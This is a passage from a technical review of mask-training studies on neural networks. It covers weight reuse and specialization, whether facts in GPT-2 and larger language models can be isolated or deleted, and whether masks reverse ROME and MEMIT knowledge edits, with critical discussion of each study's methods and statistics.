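A network trained on double addition has ample room for two adders, so it doesn't need to reuse weights. Csordás and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gradually filled a network's capacity with eleven tasks. Each task used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a fixed way for that task. A network that can already recognize digits needs only a new first layer to undo the scrambling and can reuse all its later layers.

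The researchers trained the weights and the mask together on one task, froze the weights that the mask selected, reinitialized the rest randomly, and moved on to the next task. The first layer could change completely for every task, so earlier tasks could not stop it from unscrambling the new input. The later layers could therefore have shared all their weights, but tasks shared less than 20% of them as long as unused weights remained. Sharing became common only once a layer had no unused weights left, which happened first in the small output layer.

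The network shared considerably more weights in the later layers when the researchers started the mask with a keep probability of 0.88 for weights from the previous task and 0.27 or 0.5 for the others. In the ordinary set-up, the penalty on the mask is the same for an old weight as for an unused one, and training can still adjust the unused one, so it is unsurprising that gradient descent learned the same operation again. The experiment shows that reuse does not arise without a reason to economize, but it does not show that networks cannot learn to reuse weights.

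Béna and Goodman studied the effect of scarcity on specialization. Their network had two halves, and each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could specialize in its own digit and send the other half only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

One measure of specialization used masks. For example, if a half contained 80% of the weights in the mask for its own digit and 20% of those in the mask for the other digit, its specialization was (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. By this measure, specialization increased substantially only when fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between the halves existed. By two measures that don't use masks, it did so only when fewer than 1% existed, or fewer than 100 connections in each direction between halves of 100 neurons.

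The follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used no masks but varied both the number of neurons and the number of connections. When each half received only its own digit, the number of connections between the halves mattered most. When both halves received both digits, the size of the halves mattered most, and specialization appeared at about the size where one half alone could no longer recognize both digits. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because one digit could then usually be inferred from the other.

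Scarcity prevented duplication in both experiments, although it led the network to share weights in one and to divide the work in the other. In the first, a network with too little space for eleven digit readers has to reuse one, while in the second, the two halves are too small for each to learn to read both digits. Béna and Goodman likewise suggest that training does not push a network with abundant resources to share or reuse them. But their networks were tiny and solved one artificial task, so the thresholds themselves are unlikely to carry over to other networks.

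### Rules or particular combinations?

Reuse matters most for systematic generalization, the ability to apply known rules to new combinations. Someone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can also follow "jump twice". In SCAN, the dataset of written commands, the correct output for "jump twice" is "JUMP JUMP". In one of its training-test splits, "jump" occurs in training only by itself, and the test set contains commands that combine it with other words. In another, the test commands require longer outputs than any in training. Earlier work showed that ordinary networks do badly on such splits.

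This failure could mean that a network learned the right rules but had too little evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", or it may have learned only patterns for when to produce each output, rather than rules. Csordás and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by first training networks on a random sample of all types of command, including combinations with "jump", so that the networks had all the evidence they needed. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the training part of a restricted split, and tested the subnetwork on the combinations that this split left out.

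The subnetworks lost much of their accuracy on these combinations in both an LSTM and a small transformer. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask for the "jump" split had removed almost half of the weights that lead to the output "JUMP". The researchers concluded that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations rather than general rules. The subnetworks still did clearly better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted data, so the masks kept at least some of what the full network had learned about those combinations.

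Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They trained a separate transformer on easy, medium and hard items for each of five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms. When they then trained masks on the easy items and applied them to the hard ones, accuracy dropped consistently. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret, because the hard set may include some easy items that a subnetwork can solve.

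The full network solves the missing combinations, but the subnetwork solves only those it was trained on, so the mask must have removed weights needed only for the missing combinations. The researchers conclude that the network had no general rule for both sets of combinations, because such a rule would use the same weights for both.

The last step is open to question, because the penalty removes any weight that is not needed on the training split, including weights that both kinds of command use. For example, suppose that two weights of 1 both carry the signal that the verb is "jump", and the network outputs "JUMP" if their sum exceeds the score of the best competing word. That score is 0.5 for the command "jump" and 1.5 for "jump twice", which has more plausible alternatives. The full network's sum is 2, so it answers both commands correctly. A mask trained on "jump" alone needs to keep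 only one of the weights, since 1 is more than 0.5. The masked network then fails on "jump twice", even though the full network used both weights for both commands and neither weight was specific to a combination.

A mask could remove other parts of a rule-based solution in the same way. A general procedure for adding numbers needs weights to read the seventh digit, but training a mask on shorter numbers doesn't reward keeping them. Similarly, the SCAN split with longer outputs may need weights to track positions that never occur in training.

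As a control, Csordás and colleagues also trained masks on the full range of examples. These masks kept most of the accuracy on the hard mathematical items, so the penalty was not simply too strong. However, this control can't rule out the problem with "jump twice", because a mask trained on both commands would have kept both weights.

Varying the strength of the penalty would help distinguish the two accounts. Even a weak penalty eventually removes a weight that has no effect on the training commands. A weight that makes a correct answer more certain still reduces the loss slightly, so it should survive a weak penalty and disappear only under a stronger one. If accuracy on the missing combinations recovered under a weak penalty, the weights removed by the stronger penalty were probably shared.

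*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* instead trains the mask on the missing combinations themselves, to look inside an ordinary transformer for a subnetwork that generalizes.

This 2025 paper uses subnetwork probing, a form of mask training in which the mask learns little about the task. The penalty then does not favor removing weights that only the new combinations need. A subnetwork found this way would show that the transformer contains weights that can handle the combinations, though the full network may not rely on those weights.

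### Why reuse is hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks fail to reuse weights because they are bad at routing, or moving data to where it is processed. To use one adder for a + b and c + d, a network must bring both pairs to the adder in the same format and send each result to the right output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same weights that transform the data. Passing numbers on unchanged requires weights with a special structure, which training rarely produces. Learning a second adder next to the second pair of inputs is easier.

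The control experiment with copied weights supports this explanation. Once both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same format, the same hidden weights worked for both. Besides routing, other possible causes are that the networks had plenty of capacity and that nothing in their training rewarded a smaller solution.

Attention in transformers solves only part of the problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it could compute a · b and c · d with a single multiplier. For a · b · c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer, which has different weights. Csordás and colleagues add that attention moves whole vectors and cannot pick out or rearrange the numbers within them. Their small transformer had the same difficulties on SCAN as the LSTM.

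### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Csordás and colleagues compared groups of SCAN commands but did not look for the weights that perform a single operation, such as "repeat". Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out this gap in *Break It Down* and look for such weights in other tasks. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a task into subroutines and carries them out in separate subnetworks.

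In one of Lepori and colleagues' tasks, a network sees four images, each with two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn what the whole arrangement looks like. After training a network on the full rule, they trained a mask on "inside" alone, whether or not the shapes touched. They then tested the subnetwork on images that broke only the "inside" part of the rule and on images that broke only the "touching" part.

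If the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and removing it should have the opposite effect. Neither test should show a difference if the network has learned only the whole arrangement. The study covered three visual rules in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and two grammatical rules in BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer. One grammatical rule was subject-verb agreement, with a subroutine for whether each is singular or plural. The researchers trained all the networks without dropout because dropout encourages redundancy.

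Each rule has two subroutines, which gives 16 combinations of network and subroutine. The subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine in all 16, but in the removal test the difference was significant at the 5% level in only eight. For example, ResNet50 seemed to detect touching with a separate subnetwork when its task combined touching with the number of shapes, but removing the subnetwork for number gave no clear result. With only three trained networks per task, the test may have missed some real differences.

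The keep test alone is weak evidence here, because Lepori and colleagues also found subnetworks that did better on one subroutine than on the other when they trained masks on networks with random weights. Removing these subnetworks reduced the random ResNet50 to guessing on both subroutines, and in the random BERT-Small it often had the opposite of the expected effect. Removal results differed significantly between trained and random networks in seven of the ten cases compared, including all four in BERT-Small.

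The researchers' method of choosing masks probably exaggerates the separation. For each network and subroutine, they tried up to 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first masked layer. From the settings whose masks reached at least 90% accuracy on their own subroutine, they chose those that separated the two subroutines most in the removal test on validation data. They then used the same settings for the random networks, without tuning them for those networks. The results are therefore better evidence that a separate subnetwork can be found in many trained networks than that an arbitrarily chosen mask would find it.

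The subnetworks also varied widely in size. For the same task and subroutine, the mask selected about 4% of the maskable weights in one ResNet50 and about 42% in another that differed only in its random seed, though the two masks started at different layers. This variation makes it hard to say how many weights a subroutine needs.

Lepori and colleagues also measured how much the masks overlapped in one ResNet50. Three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while three masks for the number of shapes had IoUs between 0.13 and 0.52. In the convolutional layers, the weights common to all the "inside" masks and those common to all the "number" masks had an IoU between 0.03 and 0.12. Random masks of similar sizes would have an IoU of very roughly 0.06 to 0.11. The two subroutines therefore share about as many weights as they would if their locations were unrelated, and they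 do not seem to be separated more than that.

Pretraining on text made the subnetworks in BERT-Small more clearly separate. In ResNet50, pretraining on images from the same tasks had no obvious effect, so the benefit may depend on the type of data or the amount of pretraining.

These results are further evidence of specialization, both in harder tasks and among the parts of a single task. They are consistent with the finding that networks fail to reuse weights, because no subroutine in the study occurs in two places. A network could have a separate subnetwork for "inside" and still learn a second one if another part of the task needed it.

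### Newer tests on transformers

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) applies a similar approach to a larger set of operations. It uses a transformer with about 58 million parameters, trained on operations that edit strings of symbols and on combinations of them. The researchers trained a mask for each operation and tested the resulting circuit on the other operations too. If a circuit for one operation also performs another, the two may share a mechanism. But these masks select activations, the values that neurons and attention heads pass on, and two operations can use the same activation while computing it with different weights.

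*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) examines individual weights in feedforward networks and a very small transformer, trained on five rules for calculating with binary sequences. For each rule, the researchers estimated how much removing each weight would change the output and kept the weights with the highest scores, rather than training a mask. The change is approximately the weight multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it, so they didn't have to remove every weight in turn.

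In the transformer, the weights selected for a rule preserved that rule and did worse on the others. In the feedforward networks, the subnetworks for different rules also shared some structure. These results agree with the partial separation of addition and multiplication, and because the scores come from a different method, they make it less likely that mask training produced that separation. However, scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant ones. The five rules, like addition and multiplication, are different functions, so they test specialization rather than reuse. To test reuse, the transformer would have to perform the same rule at two different depths, where it cannot share weights simply by applying one layer at several positions.

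## Can the weights that a language model needs for particular facts be isolated?

A fact is narrower than an operation such as addition because it concerns one answer to one kind of question, and a language model uses the same weight matrices for many facts. Bayazit and colleagues hypothesize that a limited subset of weights encodes any given fact. They look for this subset with the removal test, in which removing the right weights should make the model lose only the chosen facts.

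### From facts to sentences

Each fact is a triplet of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (house, IsA, building). A template turns it into the sentence "A house is a building". The model receives everything before the last word, and a lower perplexity on "building" means it gives the right answer a higher probability. Bayazit and colleagues used only single-token tails. They tried several templates for each triplet and kept the one with the lowest perplexity.

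The triplets come from WordNet, a lexical database, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. All the WordNet facts have the form "X is a kind of Y", while ConceptNet also has other relations, such as what a thing is made of or used for. The researchers chose each group of facts to remove by starting from one concept and following links for up to three steps. From "fruit", for example, they collected the facts that fruit can be eaten, that wine is made of fruit and that champagne is a wine. The seven WordNet groups contain 11 to 19 facts each, and the three ConceptNet groups contain 36 to 40. Each mask covers a whole group, so none isolates a single fact.

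The model also has to keep its other knowledge. To train for this, the researchers used other facts from the same database (9,751 from WordNet and 5,455 from ConceptNet), along with text from Wikipedia. They measured side effects on facts and text held back from training.

### The four losses

Let r(x) = f(x, (1 − m) ⊙ θ) be the output of the model after removal, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training loss has four terms:

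- suppression, on the target facts: D_KL(U ‖ r(x)), where U gives every token the same probability
- maintenance of other facts: D_KL(f(x, θ) ‖ r(x))
- maintenance of language: the same divergence, on ordinary text
- size: the average of σ(l) over all mask logits

D_KL is the KL divergence. The total is 1.5 times the suppression term, plus the two maintenance terms, plus λ times the size term. The factor λ is 2 for the first half of training and then rises to 3.

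The suppression term is large when the model is confident. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have a divergence of 2.08 from the uniform distribution, and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have a divergence of 0.05. A uniform output requires more than forgetting the fact. A model that had never learned what a café is would still predict a noun after "A café is a kind of", whereas a uniform output gives "the" and "restaurant" the same probability. The maintenance terms oppose the suppression term because they penalize any change in the model's predictions about other things.

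Every weight starts with a 0.45 probability of being selected, just below the threshold of 0.5, so the thresholded mask is empty at first. Training took 40,000 steps for GPT-2 small. Bayazit and colleagues then chose among saved versions of the mask. They first looked for one that raised perplexity by at least 35 on the target facts, but by no more than 5 on other facts and 1 on ordinary text. If no version met these limits, they relaxed the limits in steps. The small side effects they found were therefore also a criterion for choosing the mask.

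They masked only the upper half of the layers because earlier research had found that the first layers of a transformer mostly process low-level features of language, which knowledge may depend on. Their comparison on GPT-2 small supports this choice. Masking all 12 layers raised perplexity on other facts by 11.8, and on average only about one saved version per run met the limits. Masking the upper six layers raised it by 0.4, and about 104 versions met the limits. Masking only the top three layers worked about as well, so the researchers chose six to cover more of the model.

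### What removal does to GPT-2

The table shows the average perplexity of GPT-2 small before removing weights and the change afterward. The random control masks remove the same share of each weight matrix as the learned masks, so any difference in their effects comes from which weights they remove within each matrix.

| | Selected share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
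| WordNet, before removal | – | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| learned mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| random control mask | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| ConceptNet, before removal | – | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| learned mask | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| random control mask | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |

The learned masks damaged the target facts far more than the random masks did, and damaged everything else less. The effect varied widely, from +62 for the group around "building" to +2,217 for the group around "magnitude". Without "magnitude", the WordNet average would be about +320. For the group around "change", one random seed gave +39 and another gave +1,406.

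Perplexity also makes the loss of knowledge look more complete than it is. Bayazit and colleagues report that the log-probability of the correct word fell by 1.1 on average for WordNet, so its probability fell to about a third of its earlier value. For ConceptNet, it fell to about 40% of its earlier value. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the remaining model's perplexity is far lower than that.

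GPT-2 small predicted these facts only weakly even before any weights were removed. A perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the correct word, whose average rank among all possible next words was 45. Removing the weights worsened the average rank by 321 places. The masks therefore weaken the model's preference for the correct word, but often the model would not have answered with that word even with its weights intact.

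The researchers repeated the experiment with three WordNet groups and two seeds in the larger GPT-2 models. Each cell shows the change for the learned mask, with the random control in brackets:

| Model | Selected share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (345 million) | 3.6% | +256 (+32) | +2.5 (+9.2) | +0.7 (+3.0) |
| GPT-2 large (774 million) | 1.8% | +5,780 (+7) | +3.2 (+2.9) | +0.2 (+0.8) |
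| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.7% | +537 (+2) | +3.2 (+0.1) | 0.0 (+0.1) |

Suppression worked at every size, although one of the six masks for GPT-2 medium failed and slightly lowered the perplexity of its target facts. The side effects look worse in the larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the learned mask raised the perplexity of other facts by about 10%, from 30.8 to 34.0, while a random mask hardly changed it. The learned mask therefore no longer does less damage to other facts than a random one, although this damage is small compared with the damage to the target facts.

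### What each loss contributes

Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks without one of the terms, using three WordNet groups and two seeds:

| Training loss | Selected share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four terms | 1.4% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| without suppression | 0.5% | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| without other facts | 0.2% | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| without ordinary text | 0.8% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

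Without the loss term for other facts, the mask became much smaller and destroyed the model's knowledge of "X is a kind of Y" in general. Yet perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2, so good performance on such text is very weak evidence that a mask has left other facts intact.

The usual subnetworks were not required to pass the keep test, but in another variant the researchers trained a mask so that the selected weights alone would predict the target facts. The mask selected 0.2% of the weights. Removing them raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts but also by 84 on other facts, so weights that can produce a fact are not necessarily specific to it. Adding the same requirement to the four original terms kept the side effects small but raised the share of weights selected from 1.4% to 4.3%.

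### How isolated is a fact?

The six masked layers in GPT-2 small have about 7.1 million maskable weights each, or 42.5 million in total. A mask that selects 1.4% of them removes about 595,000 weights. The WordNet groups contain 14 facts on average, so the mask removes roughly 42,000 weights per fact.

This number depends on the model, the group of facts and the strength of the size penalty, so it is not a general measure of how many weights a fact needs. The ConceptNet groups have more than twice as many facts but smaller subnetworks, so they come to about 10,000 weights per fact. In GPT-2 XL, 0.7% of the maskable weights is about 5 million, or more than 300,000 per fact. The set of weights is not unique either, since masks trained with different seeds share only 3–4% of their weights. "Isolated" can therefore only mean that removing some small share of the weights together weakens one group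 of related facts much more than the other facts tested. It does not mean that each fact has its own place, or that the selected weights do nothing else.

The choice of control facts also leaves a gap in the test. To keep them separate from the target facts, Bayazit and colleagues excluded every fact that shares a head or tail with any target group. Suppose that a mask makes the model less likely to answer "map" to any question of the form "X is a kind of". Perplexity would rise on the target fact that a chart is a map, even though the mask had not specifically removed the link between "chart" and "map". The control facts would not reveal this, because none of them has "map" as its answer. Ordinary text would hardly reveal it either, since removing all such facts had little effect on the model's performance there.

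Some groups make this shortcut easy. The 19 facts around "location" and the 12 around "magnitude" each have only seven different tails, and these two groups showed the largest drops in log-probability. Seven groups are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would pair the same tails with new heads, for example by checking whether the model still completes "An atlas page is a kind of" with "map".

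The target results were measured on the same sentences that trained the mask, so it could also have learned to disrupt a particular wording. The researchers therefore tested three WordNet groups on 20 other wordings. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 492, 685 and 916, while perplexity on other facts rose by 3 for one group and fell for the other two. They conclude that the subnetworks generalize to new wordings.

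These increases are smaller in relative terms, because GPT-2 small's average perplexity on the target facts in these wordings was already 3,231 before removal. If each group started near that average, its perplexity rose by only 15–28%, whereas perplexity in the original wording at least doubled. This test also has no random control masks. The direction of the change supports the researchers' conclusion, but the model hardly expressed the facts in these wordings even before removal, so there was little knowledge to remove.

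### A test that needs the facts

If a subnetwork is critical for certain facts, a model without it should do worse on questions that depend on them, even after fine-tuning on the task. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions built from ConceptNet, with five possible answers each. They could match 363 of the 1,221 test questions to a suitable ConceptNet fact. They trained a mask to suppress those facts in GPT-2 small, removed the selected weights and then fine-tuned the remaining model in three ways.

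Head tuning trains only a new output layer that chooses among the answers. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those that the mask set to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The last column is calculated from the reported changes for the 363 questions and for the whole test set.

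| Fine-tuning | 363 questions, nothing removed | Learned mask | Random control mask | Learned mask, other 858 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head tuning | 37.2 | −14.4 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| LoRA | 48.7 | −4.0 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| full fine-tuning | 42.8 | −3.6 | +2.4 | −5.8 |

With 363 questions and an accuracy of about 43%, the standard error of one accuracy is √(0.43 × 0.57/363), or about 2.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies can be as large as 3.7 points, though it is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same questions. The drop of 14.4 points under head tuning is far larger than this error and leaves the model at 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The drops of 4.0 and 3.6 points could be due to chance.

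The results with full fine-tuning also don't show that the damage is specific, because accuracy fell more on the other 858 questions than on the 363. Some of the 858 may also depend on the suppressed facts, since the researchers could not match every question to a fact. Still, a clean removal should lower accuracy more on the 363.

As a further check, they split the 363 questions into two halves, trained a mask for each half and tested both masks on both halves. Averaged over the three kinds of fine-tuning, accuracy was 3.6 points lower on the half that a mask had targeted. Under head tuning, the mask for the first half lowered accuracy on its own questions by 15.1 points, compared with 1.8 for a random mask. The mask for the second half lowered accuracy on its own questions by 9.9 points, compared with 6.2 for a random mask. So the evidence for a loss specific to the targeted questions comes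 mainly from head tuning, and from only one of the two halves.

### Do different tasks use the same stored fact?

A model can need the same fact to complete a sentence, answer an open question or pick an option from a list. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether language models draw on one stored fact in all these cases, as a database would. The researchers used facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, and asked for each fact in six formats.

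Their first experiment followed OLMo-3-7B, a model with publicly available training checkpoints, through 105 stages of training. Suppose the model can fill in the capital of France at step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple-choice questions at step 99,000. If both formats use the same stored fact, it should be able to choose Paris by step 99,000. In general, once the model can retrieve a fact in one format, it should be able to retrieve it in any other format it has mastered.

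This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters. The larger model's rate fell to 33.5% when answers had to meet a stricter confidence threshold to count. Elhelo and colleagues regard the failures as direct evidence against a single store.

They may overstate this, because they count a format as mastered once the model reliably retrieves 25% of the facts in it. At that stage, the model still gets most questions in the format wrong. It could fail on Paris because it handles lists of options badly, even if it uses the same stored fact as before. Some questions are also harder than others for reasons unrelated to storage, because the wrong options were other answers from the same dataset.

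In their second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues adapted the mask training of Bayazit and colleagues to four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The masks select whole attention heads and neurons instead of single weights. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to select components whose removal would spoil the answer in that format, but not answers about the same fact in other formats or about other facts in the same format. They used only facts that the model already answered well in every format, which avoids the problem of GPT-2's weak initial knowledge.

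In OLMo-2-7B, removing the components selected for a country's official language lowered accuracy in the target format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by no more than 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. These results are for wordings not used to train the masks.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the country's name with meaningless characters, so the question no longer identified the country. They then set the selected components to their values from the original question. This restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy in the target format, but little or none in the others. Results were similar for the other models and datasets.

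The masks for different formats selected different components, as expected, because the researchers excluded any component that an earlier mask for the same fact had selected. They report that the masks barely overlapped even without this rule. But the loss also favours separation, because it penalizes a mask for any effect on other formats. Even if most of the components behind a fact served all formats and only a few served one, a mask would have to select those few and exclude the shared ones.

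The experiment with restored values has a similar limitation. The values came from a run in which the whole model had processed the original question, so the selected components may only have passed on an answer that earlier, shared components had retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues show that a model needs some components for a fact in only one format. It is still unknown whether the formats share the remaining components, and they acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture.

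Results from Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that different formats share some components. They measured how cleanly a mask could disable a fact in one format, using a score where 0 means a complete loss with no side effects. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges or selects one. Judging or selecting an answer therefore seems to depend more on components that other formats also need.

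Bayazit and colleagues trained their GPT-2 masks only on sentence completion, but removing the selected weights also sharply reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions under head tuning. Their loss did not penalize damage to other formats, so the masks could include weights that those formats share with sentence completion. A mask can therefore find either the shared or the format-specific weights that support a fact, depending on which side effects the loss penalizes.

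None of these experiments shows whether facts learned in pretraining can be isolated at the level of single weights in a model with 7 billion parameters. Bayazit and colleagues masked single weights in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and note that they did not test models with 7 billion. The masks for larger models select much coarser units, except those of Holmov and colleagues, who masked single weights in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but for facts that researchers had inserted by editing.

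### Deleted or only blocked?

A model that can no longer state a fact may have lost the information itself, or only one way of retrieving it. The removal test cannot distinguish these cases because the output is the same.

The results on CommonsenseQA suggest that at least part of the loss can be reversed. The drop was 14.4 points with head tuning, which cannot change anything inside the model, but only about 4 points with LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can create new pathways through it. However, the training and test questions both come from ConceptNet, so the model may have learned some related facts afresh. Bayazit and colleagues mention both possibilities for models from which they had removed whole neurons, and cite a 2024 study by Lo, Barez and Cohen in which language models relearned removed concepts.

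Without any retraining, Elhelo and colleagues removed the components for a fact in one format and then asked the model to reason in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, removal lowered accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Most of the facts were still in the model and could be retrieved with a few sentences of reasoning.

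The researchers suggest that reasoning draws on the components for other formats. When they removed the components for a different format instead, direct answers lost at most 8% and reasoned answers lost 11–31%. They counted only the most damaging removal for each fact, which inflates both figures, but the difference between them supports the researchers' explanation.

This is a clear case of blocking, but the design made that likely because each mask had to leave the fact intact in all other formats. The masks for GPT-2 did not have this restriction and may have removed more of the underlying information. Retraining the damaged model on half of the removed facts and testing it on the other half could test this. If the model also recovered the facts it was not retrained on, the information must have survived the removal. If it did not recover them, and needed as much training to relearn a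 removed fact as to learn a new one, deletion would be the better explanation.

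## What do masks show about facts added by fine-tuning or editing?

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and there is usually no copy of it that lacks just one of them. When researchers add a fact to a finished model, they have the weights from before and after. They can therefore limit the search to the weights that changed, and they can also undo part of the change. If m marks the selected weights, the restored model is

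θ_restored = m ⊙ θ_before + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_after.

If restoring the changed weights to their original values makes the new fact disappear, the model needed those changes to produce it. Removing the weights by setting them to zero is a cruder test, because it deletes their original values along with the changes. For example, if an edit raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, restoring the weight shifts it by 0.02, while removing it shifts it by 0.52.

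### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Knowledge editing calculates a change to a model's weights that replaces one answer with another, such as "radium" with "krypton" after "Marie Curie discovered". The ROME method treats one matrix in a middle layer as a memory that takes a key and returns a value. The key is a list of numbers representing the subject, and the value makes certain answers more likely. ROME adds a rank-one matrix (a column of numbers multiplied by a row) to the original matrix so that the key for "Marie Curie" returns a value that favours "krypton".

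MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several consecutive layers. It looks for a change that gives the edited keys their new values while preserving the values of many other keys (*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, 2025).

A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) can illustrate a rank-one edit. It returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0). Adding a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (3, 0) makes it return (0, 3) instead, while the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). The edit also changes the output for a key that resembles the edited one, so (1, 1) now returns (0, 4) instead of (1, 1).

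### One mask for 3,000 edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They used ROME to make 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing editing methods. Each edit produced a different version of the same matrix. They then trained one mask for all the versions. For each fact, they swapped in its edited matrix, multiplied it by the shared mask and ran the model on the prompt. A mask that only cancelled features specific to one edit would fail on the others.

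With MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 training facts together and masked only the last of the edited layers. The test set is another 1,000 facts, also inserted together. Because all the training facts share one edited matrix, this is a weaker test of whether the mask works across different edits.

The loss combines a goal with two limits. If o is the original answer and o* the new one, it is

L = β · D_KL + max(0, share removed − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − log(P(o)/P(o*))).

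The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The second is the penalty for removing more than 10% of the matrix. The third is zero when the original answer is at least e³ (about 20) times as probable as the new one. If the original answer has probability 0.02 and the new one 0.01, the natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.69, so this term is 3 − 0.69 = 2.31.

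An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one. Before masking, this was true of at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits. The table also shows how often the masked model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's:

| Method and model | Removed from edited layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Same top token, unseen edits |
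|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The unseen edits involve new facts but the same ten relations as the training edits, such as a person's native language. On ten other relations, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. The 59% may be little better than chance, because reversal only compares two answers, and a model that had no information about either might still rank the original higher about half of the time.

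Matching the unedited model's top token is a stricter requirement, but that token may not be the correct answer. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.045 before editing, so its top token must often have been a different token.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text shows how the mask affects other abilities:

| Method and model | Original | Edited | Edited and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
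| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The mask repaired much of the damage that ROME did to GPT-2 XL. In one extreme case, an edit raised perplexity to nearly 22 million, and the mask lowered it to 55. But in the LLaMA-3.2 model edited with MEMIT, the mask added more damage than the edits had done and left perplexity about 32% above the original.

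### The mask mostly removes weights that the edit barely changed

Holmov and colleagues found that editing changed the masked weights less, on average, than the rest of the matrix. If the mask had located the edits, we would expect it to select the weights that changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the change had an average norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 18.47 over the whole matrix but only 1.85 over the masked positions. The mask therefore covers only about 1% of the squared change, though it covers 10% of the weights. In LLaMA-3.2, the norms were 3.91 and 0.57, so the mask covers about 2% of the squared change.

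Setting weights to zero can cancel an edit even if the edit didn't change those weights. Suppose two weights, 0.2 and 1.0, each receive an input of 1, so their sum is 1.2. An edit raises the first weight to 1.2 and the sum to 2.2. Setting the second weight to zero brings the sum back to 1.2. Restoring the second weight to its original value would do nothing, because it already has that value.

The learned mask may work this way, by weakening parts of the original layer whose loss happens to offset the edit. The mask also removes weights unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, most of the edited matrix's 1,600 output dimensions keep over 90% of their weights, while one loses 74.6%. If the mask weakens a few outputs that most edits rely on, it could reverse many edits without identifying the changes that made them.

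Restoring the masked weights would test this explanation, but the researchers compared removal with restoration only for simpler ways of choosing weights:

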